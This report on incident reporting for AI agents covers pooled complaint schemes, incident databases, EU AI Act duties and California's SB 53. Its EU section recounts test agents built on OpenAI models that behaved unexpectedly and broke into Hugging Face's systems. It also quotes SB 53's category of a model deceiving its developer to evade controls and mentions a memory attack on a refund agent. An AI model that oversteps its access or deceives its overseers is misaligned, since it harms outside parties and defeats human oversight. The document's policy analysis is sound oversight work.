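*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes schemes that collect reports of problems with a single AI system. Anyone the system affects could submit a report, including people who never used it. Hundreds of similar reports suggest a fault in the product rather than a fluke, so the organisation running the scheme would look for patterns over time and act when it found one.

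Dai and colleagues' main model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the pooled reports later showed that the higher risk was limited to younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analyzing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them.

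Pooled reports can reveal a change even if nobody knows how many tasks the agent performed. If double refunds rise from 2% to 20% of complaints about an agent in the week after an update, the vendor should investigate. But a newspaper article about double refunds could cause the same rise by prompting people to check their statements.

Dai and colleagues consider three kinds of organisation that could run a reporting scheme. A vendor knows when it changed the product and can fix it, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. A customer, such as a hospital that collects doctors' comments on software for writing medical notes, can change how its staff use the product and press the vendor for improvements. An outside group can go to the press or to court, but it knows little beyond what people report and cannot change the product.

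Outside groups also run out of money. Many depend on foundation grants, and Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension that won praise but no longer exists. Even a well-funded project may have little effect. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, gathered volunteers' reports of YouTube videos they regretted watching and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

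Dai and colleagues say they know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. They also accept that the data would be one-sided, because people rarely report successes such as a refund that arrived, and that organised groups could flood a scheme with complaints.

### Public databases and the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor already publish public records of AI incidents. Both draw on news articles, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. Ezell and colleagues point out that the entries lack the logs, system details and tool information that an investigator needs.

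News coverage also favours unusual failures. A database will probably include an agent that insults one celebrity but may miss one that costs 10,000 shoppers $40 each. If entries about agents double in a year, agents may have become less reliable, companies may be using more of them, or journalists may have become more interested.

The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database has several schemes for classifying cases by cause or type of harm, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. A buyer can learn from these databases that a certain failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

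### What European law requires

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include AI for hiring or credit decisions and AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but not an ordinary shop's refund agent. The developer of a high-risk system must design it to keep logs automatically, and both the developer and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. This is longer than 30 days, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it may still be too short for an attack planted slowly, like the one on the refund agent's memory.

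The developer must also collect data on how the system performs after sale. This is the Act's closest equivalent to a record of outcomes, but the developer analyses the data itself, and the Act does not require it to publish a success rate.

The developer must report serious incidents to the national authority. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. Industry critics say many of these terms are vague.

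Under the Commission's draft guidance, a malfunction may include misclassifications or a significant drop in accuracy, according to the law firm Hunton. But a malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. A hiring tool could therefore become much less accurate without its developer having to report anything, unless the errors also caused one of those harms, such as a breach of discrimination law.

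Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk requirements, including those on logs, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Pustozerova and colleagues say that the duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the postponed provisions define the legal framework for high-risk systems, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until they apply.

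The postponement does not cover the most capable general-purpose models. The law, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, already requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Many of these developers have also signed a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines, such as five days for a cybersecurity breach.

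An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that the attack had come from agents that behaved unexpectedly during an internal test. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

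*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies one gap, which is that the duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The wiki case exposed a second gap. OpenAI reported the incident, but it was unclear which deadline applied, if any, because nobody had shown measurable harm.

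Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. It seems that even the regulator could not work out the total from the reports it had received. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and that formal investigations could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

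### California's critical safety incidents

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that train the models that require the most computing power, so a company that builds a support agent on someone else's model does not have to report. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that companies covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

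The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, one because someone gained access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York has since adopted the same definition.

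An agent losing every customer's refund would fall outside all four. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential website that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. From 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymised, combined figures each year, so a buyer will not learn which company had which incident.

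| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Developer of the system | National authority, or the AI Office if the same company also made the underlying general-purpose model | No general duty to publish reports |
| EU, most capable models | Developer of the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
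| California | Developers of frontier models; the public may also report | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public; editors also use news reports | The database's editors | Individual incidents |

### Will companies report, and at what cost?

As with the carmakers, an AI company that searches hard for incidents will report more of them and look worse as a result. Automatic monitoring does not remove the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also found that only six of 11 AI developers clearly offered a channel for reporting problems in their public safety policies, although the others may have channels that are not listed there.

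Pustozerova and colleagues suggest learning from European aviation, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and generally avoids punishing people for honest mistakes. This works for pilots who fear losing their jobs, but an AI vendor also fears losing sales. Anonymity would therefore matter more to a vendor than a promise of no punishment, though anonymous reports don't help buyers choose between vendors. California protects employees who speak up so that problems can be reported even when companies are reluctant to do so. Large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel, according to National Law Review.

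Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing one does not amount to an admission of wrongdoing. But the facts in a report may still help someone who sues. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns of civil claims from users, but it also points out that failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

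Privacy is a harder problem, since the most useful evidence is often a conversation full of personal details. Ezell and colleagues propose leaving those details out of the report and letting investigators see the full log only when they need it. Publishing totals protects people better, though not perfectly. If a regulator announces that payment agents had 12 incidents last year, a vendor that reported nine of them can work out that its competitors had three. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories broad enough to contain many reports, though this makes the figures less informative.

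The last objection is that reporting takes a lot of work. Latham & Watkins calls the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems extensive and the deadlines short. Sidhu and colleagues propose a brief first report, with more detail to follow. The first report would include only facts a company can reasonably know at that stage, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. Some researchers want companies to report every incident, because failures that look trivial one at a time can add up to serious harm. For something as common as a failed refund, companies could report a monthly total and a random sample, which would show the same pattern with far less paperwork.

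### From incidents to outcomes

A register that recorded successes as well as failures would need to include the number of tasks each agent attempted, including those it passed to staff and those that users abandoned. Collecting these numbers should be the easiest part, because vendors that charge per resolution already count conversations automatically and could send the totals to the register every month.

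The register would also need fixed definitions. For refunds, success might mean that the correct amount reached the shopper within 14 days and that the shopper did not have to ask again. The register would count handovers and silent shoppers separately, so that nobody could quietly reclassify them as successes. If the definition changed, the register would publish results under both versions for a while. Zendesk's customers would then have seen in May 2026 that their agents had not suddenly improved.

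Finally, someone would have to find out what happened in a random sample of tasks. The register should draw the sample, because a vendor might choose its best cases, and the customer's outcome log would supply much of the evidence. Suppose the register follows up 1,000 of a million refund requests and finds that 850 shoppers got the right refund and 100 did not, but cannot trace the other 50. The success rate in the sample is between 85% and 90%, depending on those 50, and sampling error adds about two percentage points either way.

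The sample would also make incident reports more informative by showing what share of failures users report. If five of the 100 shoppers who didn't get the right refund had filed a report, that share would be roughly 5%. With only five reports, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%, but even a rough estimate for products A and B would help a buyer tell which one fails more often.

Sampling cannot replace incident reports. If an agent empties a shopper's bank account once in 100,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of including a case, but the victim will almost certainly complain.

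No regulator or industry body appears to be building such a register for AI agents. In November, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to develop the means to check AI developers' statements, including their test results, according to Uuk. Their letter is about the safety of the most powerful models rather than tasks such as handling a shop's refunds. The hospital that collects doctors' comments on its note-writing software comes closer to such a register, but it hears only about the notes that doctors choose to comment on. To work out how often the software gets notes right, it would also have to check a random sample of the others.
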